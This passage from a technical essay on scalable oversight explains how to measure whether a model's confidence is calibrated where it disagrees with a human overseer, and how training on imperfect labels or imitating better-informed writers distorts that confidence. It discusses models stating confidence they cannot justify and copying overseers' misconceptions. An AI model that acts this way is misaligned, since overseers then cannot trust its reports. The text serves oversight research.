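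The bias arises because nobody rechecks the questions on which the model and the labels make the same mistake. In the 10,000-question example, a perfect recheck of the 770 disagreements would credit the model with 9,230 + 485 right answers, or 97.15%. The true figure is 97%, and the 15 shared errors account for the difference. This difference is negligible only because the errors were independent. If the model and the labels had the same accuracies as before but shared 200 errors, they would disagree on 400 questions, and the recheck would put the model's accuracy at 99%. The recheck would miss 200 of the model's 300 errors, and a model that reported 99% confidence on every question would look perfectly calibrated while being 2 points overconfident.

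The recheck still gives the correct count for the disagreement cases, with the model right in 300 of the 400, because someone examined every one. Discrepant analysis can therefore be used to measure confidence where the model contradicts the overseer, as long as those are the questions that get rechecked. Benchmark auditors, however, usually recheck the questions where the model contradicts the key. If a study records human beliefs separately but takes its reference answers from a key corrected this way, no one will examine the questions where the overseer was right and the model and the key shared a mistake. The study will wrongly count the model as right on those questions.

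Ramesh Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking only apparent errors, and the table above also covers only rejected answers. The physics audits give some idea of how much this shortcut can miss. Ansari and colleagues reviewed all 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and found faults in 30. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all four of its attempts on only 14 problems, so rechecking only those would have missed at least 16 of the faulty ones.

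A partial remedy is to adjudicate a random sample of the agreed cases as well. In the example with 200 shared errors, a sample of 300 from the 9,600 agreed questions would contain about six of those errors. Finding six would show that 99% is too high, but would only narrow the number of shared errors to between about 70 and 410. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) compare discrepant analysis with statistical alternatives, including latent class models, which infer the unknown truth from patterns of agreement among several imperfect tests. The simplest latent class models assume that the tests err independently, so errors shared by language models would bias their results too.

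### When experts legitimately differ

Some questions have no single right answer for an adjudicator to find. Competent experts may differ over a blurry image, an ambiguous sentence or a borderline skin lesion. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats the split of expert opinion as the target for the model's confidence. If 70% of experts would call a lesion malignant, the model's confidence in "malignant" should be 70%, whereas using the majority vote as the true answer would make the target 100%.

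They demonstrated the difference on artificial data in which one of three clusters of points was ambiguous, with labels split 70/30. Adjusting a classifier's confidence to fit the majority labels reduced its ECE against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised its ECE against labels drawn from the full split of opinion from 6.3% to 9.6%. The standard score improved while the model became more overconfident on the ambiguous points. One randomly drawn expert label per question can be enough to avoid this. In their tests on image and language data, adjusting confidence with such labels worked as well as using the full split.

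When a model's confidence is checked against the overseer's belief, the label used as the true answer has to come from someone other than the overseer. If experts split 70/30 on a truly ambiguous case, a model that knows the split stays calibrated even when it contradicts the overseer, because one expert's opinion gives no further information about what the next randomly chosen expert will think.

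It is hard to decide which disagreements are legitimate. If a question has a definite answer and three in ten experts are mistaken, a target of 70% penalizes a model for being correctly more confident. The physics reviewers probably often disagreed because some of them were mistaken. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 uncertain questions apart and recorded why each was uncertain and what kind of specialist might settle it, which at least leaves open whether the disagreements were legitimate. Questions with no obtainable answer need separate treatment.

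### Using experts who know only part of the answer

Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, but several can each rule out a possible answer. A cardiologist may be sure that an illness isn't a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such exclusions. Each question has K options, and each option falls in a different specialist's field. They pick one option at random and ask its specialist, who either confirms that it is the answer or rules it out.

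Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of these exclusions in which the model had avoided the excluded option. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer coincides with it with probability 1/(K − 1), since the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. So 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

If there are four options and the model avoids the excluded one 95% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. At this accuracy, it takes about 335 exclusions to match the precision of 100 full answers.

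The method depends on choosing the option at random and on specialists being right when they exclude it. If specialists instead picked the options they found easiest to exclude, the model would probably avoid those options too, which would inflate q. The formula multiplies any excess in q by K − 1, so a q of 98% instead of 95% would raise the estimate from 85% to 94%.

These exclusions often leave the answer to an individual question unknown. But measuring calibration requires only the share of right answers in a group, so an analyst could apply the formula to the disagreement cases alone, as long as the option is chosen at random without regard to the model's answer or the overseer's. With 250 exclusions on four-option questions where the model is right 66% of the time, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for 250 full answers.

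## Measuring calibration at each level of the overseer's belief

Once every question has a recorded belief and a reference answer, an analyst can sort the questions into cells, each covering one range of model confidence and one level of overseer belief. Most measures use only three numbers from each cell: the number of questions, the model's average confidence, and the share of questions the model got right.

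### Gaps in agreement and disagreement

The signed gap is the average confidence minus the share of answers that are correct, so a positive gap means overconfidence. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the gap is −8 points where the model and overseer agree and +24 points where they disagree.

A single figure for all disagreements can still average over very different cases. Suppose the model answered "yes" against the overseer's "no" on 150 of the 250 disagreements, and "no" against the overseer's "yes" on the other 100:

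| Cell | Questions | Share right | Signed gap | Weighted absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 750 | 98% | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Model "yes", overseer "no" | 150 | 50% | +0.40 | 0.06 |
| Model "no", overseer "yes" | 100 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the fund case, "yes" means that the fund may buy, so the model would be overconfident only in advice that could lead to a forbidden purchase. An associate who knew only the 24-point figure would trust a "yes" too much and a "no" too little.

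A conditional version of expected calibration error (ECE) adds up the absolute gaps, weighting each cell by its share of the questions:

$$\text{conditional ECE} = \sum_{h}\sum_{m} \frac{n_{hm}}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_{hm} - \text{conf}_{hm}\right|$$

The index h covers the levels of the overseer's belief, and m covers the bins of model confidence. For yes/no questions, the safest approach is to use the model's confidence in "yes" and replace acc with the share of "yes". Otherwise the cell for "overseer says no, model 90% sure" would mix cases where the model agrees with the overseer and cases where it disagrees.

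The last column of the table adds up to a conditional ECE of 0.12, while the ordinary ECE is zero. With the same confidence bins, conditional ECE is never lower than ordinary ECE, and the difference is the error that cancels out when the overseer's belief levels are pooled.

Conditional ECE weights cells by size, so even a large gap in a small cell barely affects it. A 50-point gap on 2% of the questions adds only 0.01. It therefore makes sense to also report the gap in the worst cell, which here is 40 points.

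### Cross-calibration

All these gaps are zero under conditional calibration, P(yes | c, h) = c, which forecasting researchers call cross-calibration. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, extend the idea from yes/no events to quantities such as inflation. They also prove that, for yes/no events, a cross-calibrated forecaster reports the best probability anyone could derive from all the forecasts together.

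Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, use the term "cross-calibration" for language models that exchange probabilities. They note that the condition covers only those probabilities, not the observations behind them. An associate might be 80% sure of "no" after skimming the mandate or after phoning the fund's administrator. Cross-calibration treats these as the same belief, so a model can satisfy it while the associate's reasons still contain useful information.

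### Squared errors and small groups

Multicalibration requires calibration at once in every group of a chosen collection, and researchers often measure it with squared gaps. For a group g, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use the group average squared calibration error:

$$K(g) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid g)\,\big(v - P(\text{right} \mid v, g)\big)^2$$

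where v runs over the confidence values the model reports. The model in the 1,000-question example reports only one value, so K is 0.08² = 0.0064 for the agreements and 0.24² = 0.0576 for the disagreements.

A model is multicalibrated to a tolerance α if K(g) is at most α/P(g) in every group, where P(g) is the group's share of all questions. This allows much larger errors in small groups. With α = 0.01, a constant gap of 20 points passes if disagreements make up 25% of the questions, a gap of 50 points passes if they make up 4%, and any error passes if they make up 1%. A claim that a model is multicalibrated with respect to the overseer's belief therefore means little without the size of the disagreement group.

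For this reason, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports MaxECE, the highest ordinary ECE within any single group. With agreements and disagreements as the groups, MaxECE is 0.24. Without the adjustment for group size, each group contributes 0.06, so the disagreements look no worse than the agreements.

### Getting only the order right

Human-alignment is a weaker requirement. The true chance of "yes" must never fall when the model's and the overseer's confidence in "yes" both rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same:

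$$P(\text{yes} \mid c, h) \le P(\text{yes} \mid c', h') \quad \text{whenever } c \le c' \text{ and } h \le h'$$

Conditional calibration guarantees perfect human alignment, since the chance of "yes" then depends only on c, but a perfectly human-aligned model may not be conditionally calibrated. In the 1,000-question example, suppose "yes" and "no" answers are equally reliable. When the model is 90% sure of "yes", the chance of "yes" is 98% if the overseer agrees and 66% if not. When the model is 10% sure of "yes", the chance is 34% if the overseer says "yes" and 2% if the overseer says "no". These chances are all in the right order, so the model is perfectly human-aligned, even though its confidence is off by 24 points when the overseer disagrees.

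The order can also fail when overall calibration is perfect, as in this invented table of 1,000 different questions:

| | Model 60% sure of "yes" | Model 80% sure of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer leans "no" | 150 of 300 are "yes" (50%) | 20 of 100 are "yes" (20%) |
| Overseer leans "yes" | 150 of 200 are "yes" (75%) | 380 of 400 are "yes" (95%) |

Each column averages to the model's stated confidence. But when the overseer leans "no", "yes" is less likely at 80% confidence than at 60%. This would mislead anyone who trusts the model more when it is more confident, as people usually do.

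Maximum alignment error is the largest such reversal, which here is 50% − 20%, or 0.30. Expected alignment error is the average reversal over all pairs of cells that the condition compares, with pairs in the right order counting as zero. The table has nine such pairs, including each cell paired with itself, and only one is reversed, so the expected alignment error is 0.30/9, or about 0.033.

Neither measure accounts for how many questions a cell holds. Expected alignment error also shrinks as an analyst adds correctly ordered cells, so values from different grids aren't comparable.

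### Alignment errors in real data

The earlier painting and census tasks (Art and Census below) come from the public Human-AI Interactions dataset, which also has tasks on detecting sarcasm in Reddit posts and recognizing US cities in photos. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used 15,063 predictions from 471 people in the US, all of whom had been told that the classifier's advice was 80% accurate. They divided the classifier's confidence into eight ranges and the human's into three, and left out cells with fewer than 30 predictions. The 6-point and 30-point reversals are the maximum alignment errors for the two tasks:

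| Task | ECE | Largest gap in any confidence bin | Expected alignment error | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.084 | 0.186 | 0.00045 | 0.058 |
| Census | 0.109 | 0.270 | 0.0090 | 0.298 |

Expected alignment error differs most between the tasks. It is 20 times as large for Census as for Art, while maximum alignment error is five times as large and ECE 1.3 times.

The minimum of 30 predictions per cell doesn't make up for the small number of distinct questions. Each question received about 118 predictions on average, so a single question could meet the minimum for a cell. A better check would resample whole questions instead of individual predictions.

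A later experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled the true probabilities. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had people guess the color of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, stated their confidence that the drawn card was red, and then received an AI's confidence. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design because, at each level of its confidence, the true share of red cards was above that level in half the piles and below it by the same amount in the other half.

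Three groups of about 100 people received advice from this same AI, but the researchers varied how they picked the 21 visible cards. With unbiased picks, the maximum alignment error was 0.06 and the expected alignment error was 0.0003. In another group, they showed too many black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence implied, and too many red cards when it was less red. The maximum error in that group was 0.20 and the expected error was 0.0069. Since the AI was the same, a developer can't establish human-alignment from a model's outputs alone and has to measure it with the overseers who will use the model, or with people who have similar information.

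### How many disagreements are enough

The share right in a cell of n questions has an approximate 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}{n}}$$

With 250 disagreements and 66% right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the 24-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 30. The margin is 9 points with 100 disagreements and 17 with 30. It is wider still for the difference between two cells, at 25 points if each cell holds 30 questions and has a share near 50%. The maximum alignment error is the largest of many such differences.

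*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this formula gives intervals that are too narrow when the share is near 0 or 1 or the sample is small. If a model gets 30 out of 30 right, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 89% to 100%.

Conditional ECE also ignores the direction of each gap, so random noise adds to it instead of averaging out. When the cells are small, this can make even a perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated. Suppose such a model reports 80% confidence on 1,000 questions, and an analyst divides them equally into 25 cells. Chance alone would produce a conditional ECE of about 0.05, or about 0.10 with 100 cells.

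*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows how sample size affects ordinary ECE in a test of gender bias in language models. Average ECE fell from 0.263 in samples of 50 to 0.240 in samples of 500. Small samples inflated ECE only modestly because the model's real calibration error was large; noise inflates ECE most when the real error is small. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but 0.008 understates the variation because the samples of 500 were all drawn from the same 771 questions and overlapped heavily. Samples of 500 new questions would probably have a standard deviation of about 0.012.

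One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recommend an estimator from weather forecasting that reduces each squared gap by acc(1 − acc)/(n − 1). For the 250 disagreements, this lowers the squared gap only from 0.0576 to 0.0567. With 30 questions, the same squared gap would fall to 0.050. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds a confidence interval around an estimate of this kind.

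Fewer, wider bins reduce noise but let more real errors cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues tested an image classifier after a common correction to its confidence. With 15 bins, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

A fine grid can need a lot of data. Strähl and Ziegel simulated a forecaster who knew the true probability of each event, alongside a less informed one, and sorted the forecasts into a 5-by-5 grid. The informed forecaster passed the test if, in every occupied cell, the share of events that happened fell within that forecaster's forecast range for the cell. The informed forecaster passed in only 11% of simulations with 10,000 events, and in 85% with a million. Some cells held so few events that their shares were mostly noise.

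An alternative to a grid of cells is a regression, which needs far less data because it uses all of the data at once. For yes/no questions, an analyst could predict the log odds of "yes" from the log odds of the model's confidence and the overseer's belief. Under conditional calibration, the coefficient on the model's confidence should be 1, and the intercept and the coefficient on the overseer's belief should be 0. The regression could miss errors that don't follow a steady trend, such as overconfidence only when the overseer is moderately sure.

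A few cells are enough for most studies. To estimate the noise, the analyst can repeatedly draw right and wrong answers at random, using the model's stated confidences as the true probabilities of being right, and recompute the measure each time. For the three cells in the first table, a perfectly calibrated model would have a conditional ECE of about 0.01 by chance, well below the 0.12 observed.

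### Oversampling disagreements

When experts must establish each reference answer, a random sample wastes much of their time on questions where the model and overseer agree. Suppose the model and overseer answer 10,000 questions and disagree on 10% of them, and the experts can establish answers to 400. A random sample would contain about 40 disagreements, so the margin of error for disagreements would be 15 points. If the experts instead answer 250 questions where the two disagree and 150 where they agree, that margin falls to 6 points.

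The overall figures then need weights, because each sampled disagreement represents 4 questions and each sampled agreement represents 60. If the model is right on 66% of disagreements and 98% of agreements, its unweighted accuracy in the sample is 78%, but the correct, weighted figure is 94.8%. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points, the same as a random sample of the same size, so in this case the extra precision on disagreements does not make the overall estimate less precise.

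The best split depends on how variable each group is, which nobody knows beforehand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses the similar problem of estimating how often an AI judge is mistaken about right and wrong answers. Its method is to label a small pilot sample, such as ten of each type, and use the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. This gave narrower intervals than an equal split.

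### Searching many cells

The more cells an analyst checks, the more likely one is to look miscalibrated by chance. If a model is perfectly calibrated and an analyst tests 25 independent cells at the 5% level, there is a 72% chance of at least one false alarm.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms when testing many groups. With 25 cells, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most k/25 × 5%, and flags the cells with the k smallest p-values as miscalibrated. On average, at most 5% of the flagged cells will be false alarms. The paper's guarantee is for groups that don't overlap, which suits cells of confidence and belief. If the analyst also checks overlapping groups, such as topics or question types, a method like the one in *Statistical Inference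 for Fairness Auditing* (2023) is more suitable because its confidence intervals hold for all the groups at once.

The error in the worst group can be very misleading if it isn't adjusted for noise. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, predicted which Californian households owned a tablet computer and checked up to 1,000 automatically generated groups, some with as few as 10 members. Recalibrating the predictions cut the overall error from 0.057 to 0.004, but the error in the worst group rose from 0.41 to 0.53, because that group was always tiny and its error was mostly noise. When they scaled each group's error by its expected noise, recalibration lowered the worst value from 0.057 to 0.017.

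Their measure also avoids bins. It sorts a group's predictions by confidence and finds the confidence range where the most error accumulates in one direction. It can handle weighted samples, so it works when disagreements are oversampled.

However, the scaling shrinks the measured errors for small groups, as Guy and colleagues acknowledge. In the 1,000-question example, the 24-point gap would count as about 12 points because only a quarter of the questions are disagreements. If disagreements made up 4% of the questions, the same gap would count as about 5. The scaled measure is good for finding where the evidence of miscalibration is strongest, but an overseer deciding whether to trust the model in a disagreement needs the unscaled gap.

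### Finding errors that nobody thought to look for

Grouping by the overseer's belief won't reveal every error. Fedorova and colleagues examined computer-security questions on which a predictor of Qwen3-8B's accuracy gave 70–80% confidence. The predictor had already been corrected by topic and looked well calibrated, since its confidence averaged 76.1% and Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% on questions where the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% on the rest. Similar patterns could exist among disagreements, and an analyst would have to know to check for them.

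Kobalczyk and van der Schaar developed a method that doesn't require a list of groups. For each question, they subtract the model's confidence from 1 if the answer was right, or from 0 if it was wrong. They then train a neural network to place questions with similar errors close together, and they average the errors of each question's neighbors. The network could do this trivially by isolating each question and fitting noise, so they penalize arrangements that leave questions with too few neighbors.

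In a test on 10,000 artificial data points, one cluster was overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The method recovered the errors with a correlation of 0.95, although the pooled reliability diagram looked almost perfect. The method was then applied to 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the worst region's calibration error was at least 6 points higher than the overall error, and these regions contained 41% of the test questions on average.

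These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, so the pattern may differ in the models people use. One benchmark used human preferences as its labels, so some of its regions may reflect annotators' tastes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar didn't use an overseer's beliefs, but an analyst could add them to the input. The analyst might then find, for example, that a model is overconfident mainly on legal questions where the overseer was nearly certain of the opposite answer.

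*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) suggests another way to find miscalibration. Reporting 90% confidence implies an average Brier score of 0.09. In the 1,000-question example, the actual average is 0.28 on disagreements and 0.03 on agreements. A second model with access to the overseer's beliefs could learn this difference and predict the scores better than the first model's confidence does. The paper proves that such an advantage reveals a violation of multicalibration, and that comparing the two predictions shows where the violation is.

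Whatever the search method, the analyst should test the regions on questions that were not used to find them. Even then, the intervals may be too narrow. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) fixes its regions before auditing them, but in one simulated design, all of its intervals contained the true values in 138 of 150 runs (92%), against a target of 95%.

Analysts can also test whether their audit would detect an error. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) does this with artificial data in which subgroup errors of a chosen size cancel out at every level of confidence. The same approach would work for disagreements. Before paying experts to settle real disagreements, an analyst could simulate answers with, say, a 10-point gap and count how often the audit detects it.

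### What to report

A study of a model's confidence in disagreements should report at least the following, shown here for the 1,000-question example with the three cells in the first table:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| When the overseer recorded a belief | Before seeing the model's answer |
| Whether the model had been given that belief | No |
| Source of the reference answers | Independent of the model and overseer |
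| Questions and disagreements | 1,000 and 250 |
| Sampling | All questions, no weights |
| Overall ECE | 0.00 |
| Signed gap in agreements | −8 points (±1) |
| Signed gap in disagreements | +24 points (±6) |
| Conditional ECE | 0.12 (about 0.01 expected by chance) |
| Worst cell | +40 points (±8), 150 questions |
| Maximum alignment error | 0 |
| Cells examined | 3, chosen before seeing the results |

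## What a model learns from labels that are sometimes wrong

Wrong labels in a test only distort the measurement of a model's confidence, but wrong labels in training change the confidence itself.

Developers usually train a classifier to minimize log loss, also called cross-entropy. For each question, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. Suppose that a share s of labelers would answer "yes" to some yes/no question, and the model reports a probability p of "yes". Its expected loss is

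$$-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this expression is −s/p + (1 − s)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = s. The Brier score gives the same result, as does any other proper scoring loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the reported probability equals the true chance of the outcome. The outcome here is the label, so an ideal learner ends up with P(label | question) rather than P(truth | question). How far apart the two are depends on the kind of mistakes labelers make.

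### Random slips and shared misconceptions

Suppose labelers slip at random on a share e of questions. If t is the true chance of "yes" given the model's information, then

$$s = (1-e)\,t + e\,(1-t) = e + (1-2e)\,t$$

With e = 10%, a model that has enough information to be certain of "yes" (t = 1) learns to report 90%. It is right every time, so it is 10 points underconfident. The underconfidence doesn't change its answers, because s is above 50% whenever t is. Anyone who knows e can correct the reported confidence by computing t = (s − e)/(1 − 2e).

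A shared misconception does more harm than random slips. If 80% of labelers choose the same false answer, the ideal learner assigns that answer a probability of 80%, even if it has all the information needed to work out the truth. It looks perfectly calibrated when tested against new labels from similar people, since 80% of them give the same false answer. More labels would only make its estimate of the 80% more precise. The correction for random slips makes this worse. With e = 10%, it raises the learner's confidence in the false answer from 80% to 87.5%.

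Majority voting also reduces errors from independent slips but increases errors from a misconception that most labelers share. If a developer trains on the majority answer of five labelers who each slip independently 10% of the time, a model that knows the right answer learns to report 99% confidence in it instead of 90%. On the question with the misconception, the majority is wrong 94% of the time, so the model's confidence in the false answer rises to 94%.

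Real datasets contain both kinds of error. In this invented example, an ideal learner trained on individual labels has all the information it needs to answer 1,000 questions correctly:

| Labelers' errors | Questions | Model's confidence | Share right by the labels | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips (10%) | 900 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Shared misconception (80%) | 100 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
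| All | 1,000 | 89% | 89% | 90% |

Average confidence is within a point of true accuracy, and the ECE against the labels is zero. Against the truth it is 0.17.

An overseer with the same habits as the labelers would contradict the model on 90 of the first 900 questions, where the model is always right, and on 20 of the other 100, where it is always wrong. The model is underconfident when the overseer has slipped and badly overconfident when the overseer has avoided the misconception. Over all 110 disagreements, these errors look like mild overconfidence, because the model is right 82% of the time and reports 88% confidence on average. On the remaining 80 misconception questions, the overseer and the model make the same mistake, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal it.

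### Imitating people who know different things

Labels can also miscalibrate a model even when they are all correct. Language models learn partly by imitating text people wrote, and those people often knew things the text leaves out.

Suppose a developer trains a model on memos by associates who phoned the fund's administrator before deciding whether the fund could buy. The memos are always right and end with "99% sure", but neither they nor the folders mention the calls. For a certain kind of folder, the call leads to "no" 70% of the time and "yes" 30% of the time. With h as the unrecorded result of the call, a perfect imitator writes text with probability

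$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{folder}) = \sum_h P(\text{text} \mid \text{folder}, h)\,P(h \mid \text{folder})$$

In effect, the model invents a phone call and then writes as if it had happened. It writes "no, 99% sure" in 70% of cases and "yes, 99% sure" in the other 30%, but it can't tell which cases are which, so it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Its internal probabilities of 70% and 30% are accurate, but the overseer sees only the stated 99%.

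A model that knows more than the people it imitates learns to understate its confidence. If associates who find a clause confusing write "60% sure", the model learns to write 60% even where it could justify 95%. Differences in skill cause the same kind of mismatch. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates will still copy their habit of not using a calculator.

In principle, a developer could put everything the authors knew into the training data, but much of that knowledge is implicit, and the model's output wouldn't show what was missing. A developer could also reward the model according to how well its stated confidence matches the right answers. That removes the incentive to copy someone else's certainty, but if the rewards depend on human judgments of what is right, the model again learns to predict those judgments.

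### Training strong models on weak labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested what a model learns from imperfect labels. The researchers used a small language model as the overseer and a larger one as the student, as a stand-in for humans supervising a more capable AI. They trained the overseer on correct labels, had it label new questions, and trained the student on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their main measure was how much of the gap between the overseer's score and the comparison model's score the student recovered. If the overseer scores 60%, the comparison model 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

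"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained stronger "student" models on labels from weaker "overseer" models, all from the GPT-4 family. It tested them on 22 language datasets converted to yes/no questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students nearly always outperformed their overseers. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap between the overseer's accuracy and the accuracy the student reached when trained on correct labels. On the chatbot replies, students usually recovered only about 10% of that gap.

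This is surprising given the derivation above. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that fitted the overseer's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and recover nothing. The gains come from stopping training before the student fits the labels that closely. When the student was much larger than the overseer, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once.

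Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as the overseer, separately for questions the overseer got right and wrong. This split lets us work out how often the student is right when the two disagree. Suppose the overseer is right on 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and the student agrees with it on 630 of those and on 180 of the 300 the overseer got wrong. They disagree on 70 + 120 = 190 questions, and the student is right on the 120 that the overseer got wrong, or 63%. If the student copied 90 of the overseer's mistakes instead of 180, it would be right on 210 of 280 disagreements, or 75%.

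In the experiments, the student's overall agreement with the overseer was often noticeably higher than the overseer's accuracy, which is possible only if the student copied some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. The trend also appeared in log loss, so it doesn't depend on counting only the student's top answer.

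How much students improved on their overseers depended heavily on the kind of mistake in the labels. In one test, Burns and colleagues built overseers from a subset of the features available to the student. Students could easily reproduce these overseers' errors and were barely more accurate than the overseers. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to reach the same error rate, students became far more accurate than their labels. They also added the overseer's answer to every prompt, which made copying trivial, and students recovered almost none of the gap. This is a reason for caution about human overseers, since a model trained on human writing may easily predict human misconceptions.

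### Rewarding confident disagreement

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own current answer. Training then pulls the student's probability of "yes" towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{y}$$

Here w is the overseer's probability of "yes", and ŷ is 1 if the student currently leans towards "yes" and 0 if it leans towards "no". The weight α increased gradually from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. With the smallest overseer and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed less with their overseers, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes.

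This improved accuracy, but the formula gives no reason to expect good calibration. Suppose the overseer gives "yes" a probability of 20% and α is 0.75. A student that leans towards "yes" is pulled towards 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 80%, whether it started at 55% or 99%. A student that leans slightly towards "no" is pulled towards 5%. So the strength of the student's evidence affects which answer it is trained towards, but not how confident it is trained to be. Whenever the overseer favors "no" and the student favors "yes", the target is between 75% and 87.5% if α is 0.75, and between 50% and 75% if α is 0.5.

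An 80% target is accurate only if the student is right in 80% of such disagreements. In the example above, it is right in 63% of them, so the target makes it overconfident. The extra term could still improve calibration for students that ordinary training left underconfident, and real students may not become as confident as their targets. Burns and colleagues reported their students' accuracy and agreement, but not their calibration. They could have scored the students' confidence in disagreements directly, because they had both the overseer's labels and the correct answers for the language test questions.

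The method also depends on knowing roughly how common each answer is. The researchers set the threshold for "leaning yes" so that half of each batch fell on each side, which suited their balanced datasets. A dataset with few "yes" answers would need a different threshold.

### How far the student's calibration can drift from the overseer's

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did study the student's calibration. They state a theorem that ties it to the overseer's:

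$$\left|\,\text{MCE}_{\text{student}} - \text{MCE}_{\text{overseer}}\right| \le 2\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

The marginal calibration error (MCE) adds up the errors for every possible answer. For yes/no questions it is twice the ECE, so the student's and overseer's ECEs can differ by at most √(1 − e^(−d)). The divergence d measures how far the student's probabilities are from the overseer's, averaged over questions, and is zero when they are identical. If the overseer assigns 50% to every question and the student assigns 57%, d is about 0.01, and the theorem's bound on the difference between their ECEs is 10 points. With d = 0.1, the bound is 31 points.

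The theorem is false as stated. Its proof uses the true probability for each question in place of the share of "yes" answers among all questions that receive the same confidence. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common questions, where the answer to the first is "no" and the answer to the second is "yes". An overseer who gives 50% to both is perfectly calibrated. A student that gives 49% to the first and 51% to the second has an ECE of 0.49, because the answer at 49% is always "no" and at 51% always "yes". Here d is 0.0002, so the theorem would allow a difference of about 0.014.

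The student in this example is slightly better than the overseer, so the jump reflects a weakness of ECE. Błasiok and colleagues propose instead measuring how much a predictor's confidence would have to change, on average, to make it perfectly calibrated. For this student, that change is at most 1 point. The theorem's conclusion does hold for this measure. If the student's confidence differs from the overseer's by 5 points on average, their distances from perfect calibration differ by at most 5 points. The rest of Yao and colleagues' proof shows that the average difference in confidence is at most √(1 − e^(−d)).

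Even with this repair, the bound covers only overall calibration. Suppose an overseer reports 70% confidence on every yes/no question and is right on 70% of them. A student that copies the overseer exactly has d = 0 and perfect overall calibration. But on every question the overseer gets wrong, the student assigns 70% confidence to the wrong answer.

Yao and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, another family of small language models, on choosing the less harmful of two replies. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. As the overseer got larger, the student's ECE first fell and then rose. They suggest this reflects a trade-off in which a larger overseer may be less well calibrated but closer to the student. The U-shape fits the theorem, but so would many other curves, because the theorem sets an upper limit on a difference and doesn't predict the curve's shape.

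As students trained for more rounds on the smallest overseers' labels, their accuracy and ECE both fell towards the overseer's level. The overseers were well calibrated for their size, with ECEs of 0.049 for Pythia-70M and 0.042 for GPT-2-Base, so students that copied them looked better calibrated while giving more wrong answers. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have preferred the students that trained too long. The largest GPT-2 student eventually became less accurate than its overseer, which scored 91%.

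### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach is to drop the labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the overseer was most confident about, but this stopped helping once the labels were about 70% to 80% accurate. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead trained a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from the overseer's internal state whether its answer was right. They trained it on questions with known answers, used it to score the overseer's answers on a different dataset, and trained the student on the highest-scoring answers.

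The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three students after training on different labels:

| Student (task) | Overseer | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B (general knowledge) | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
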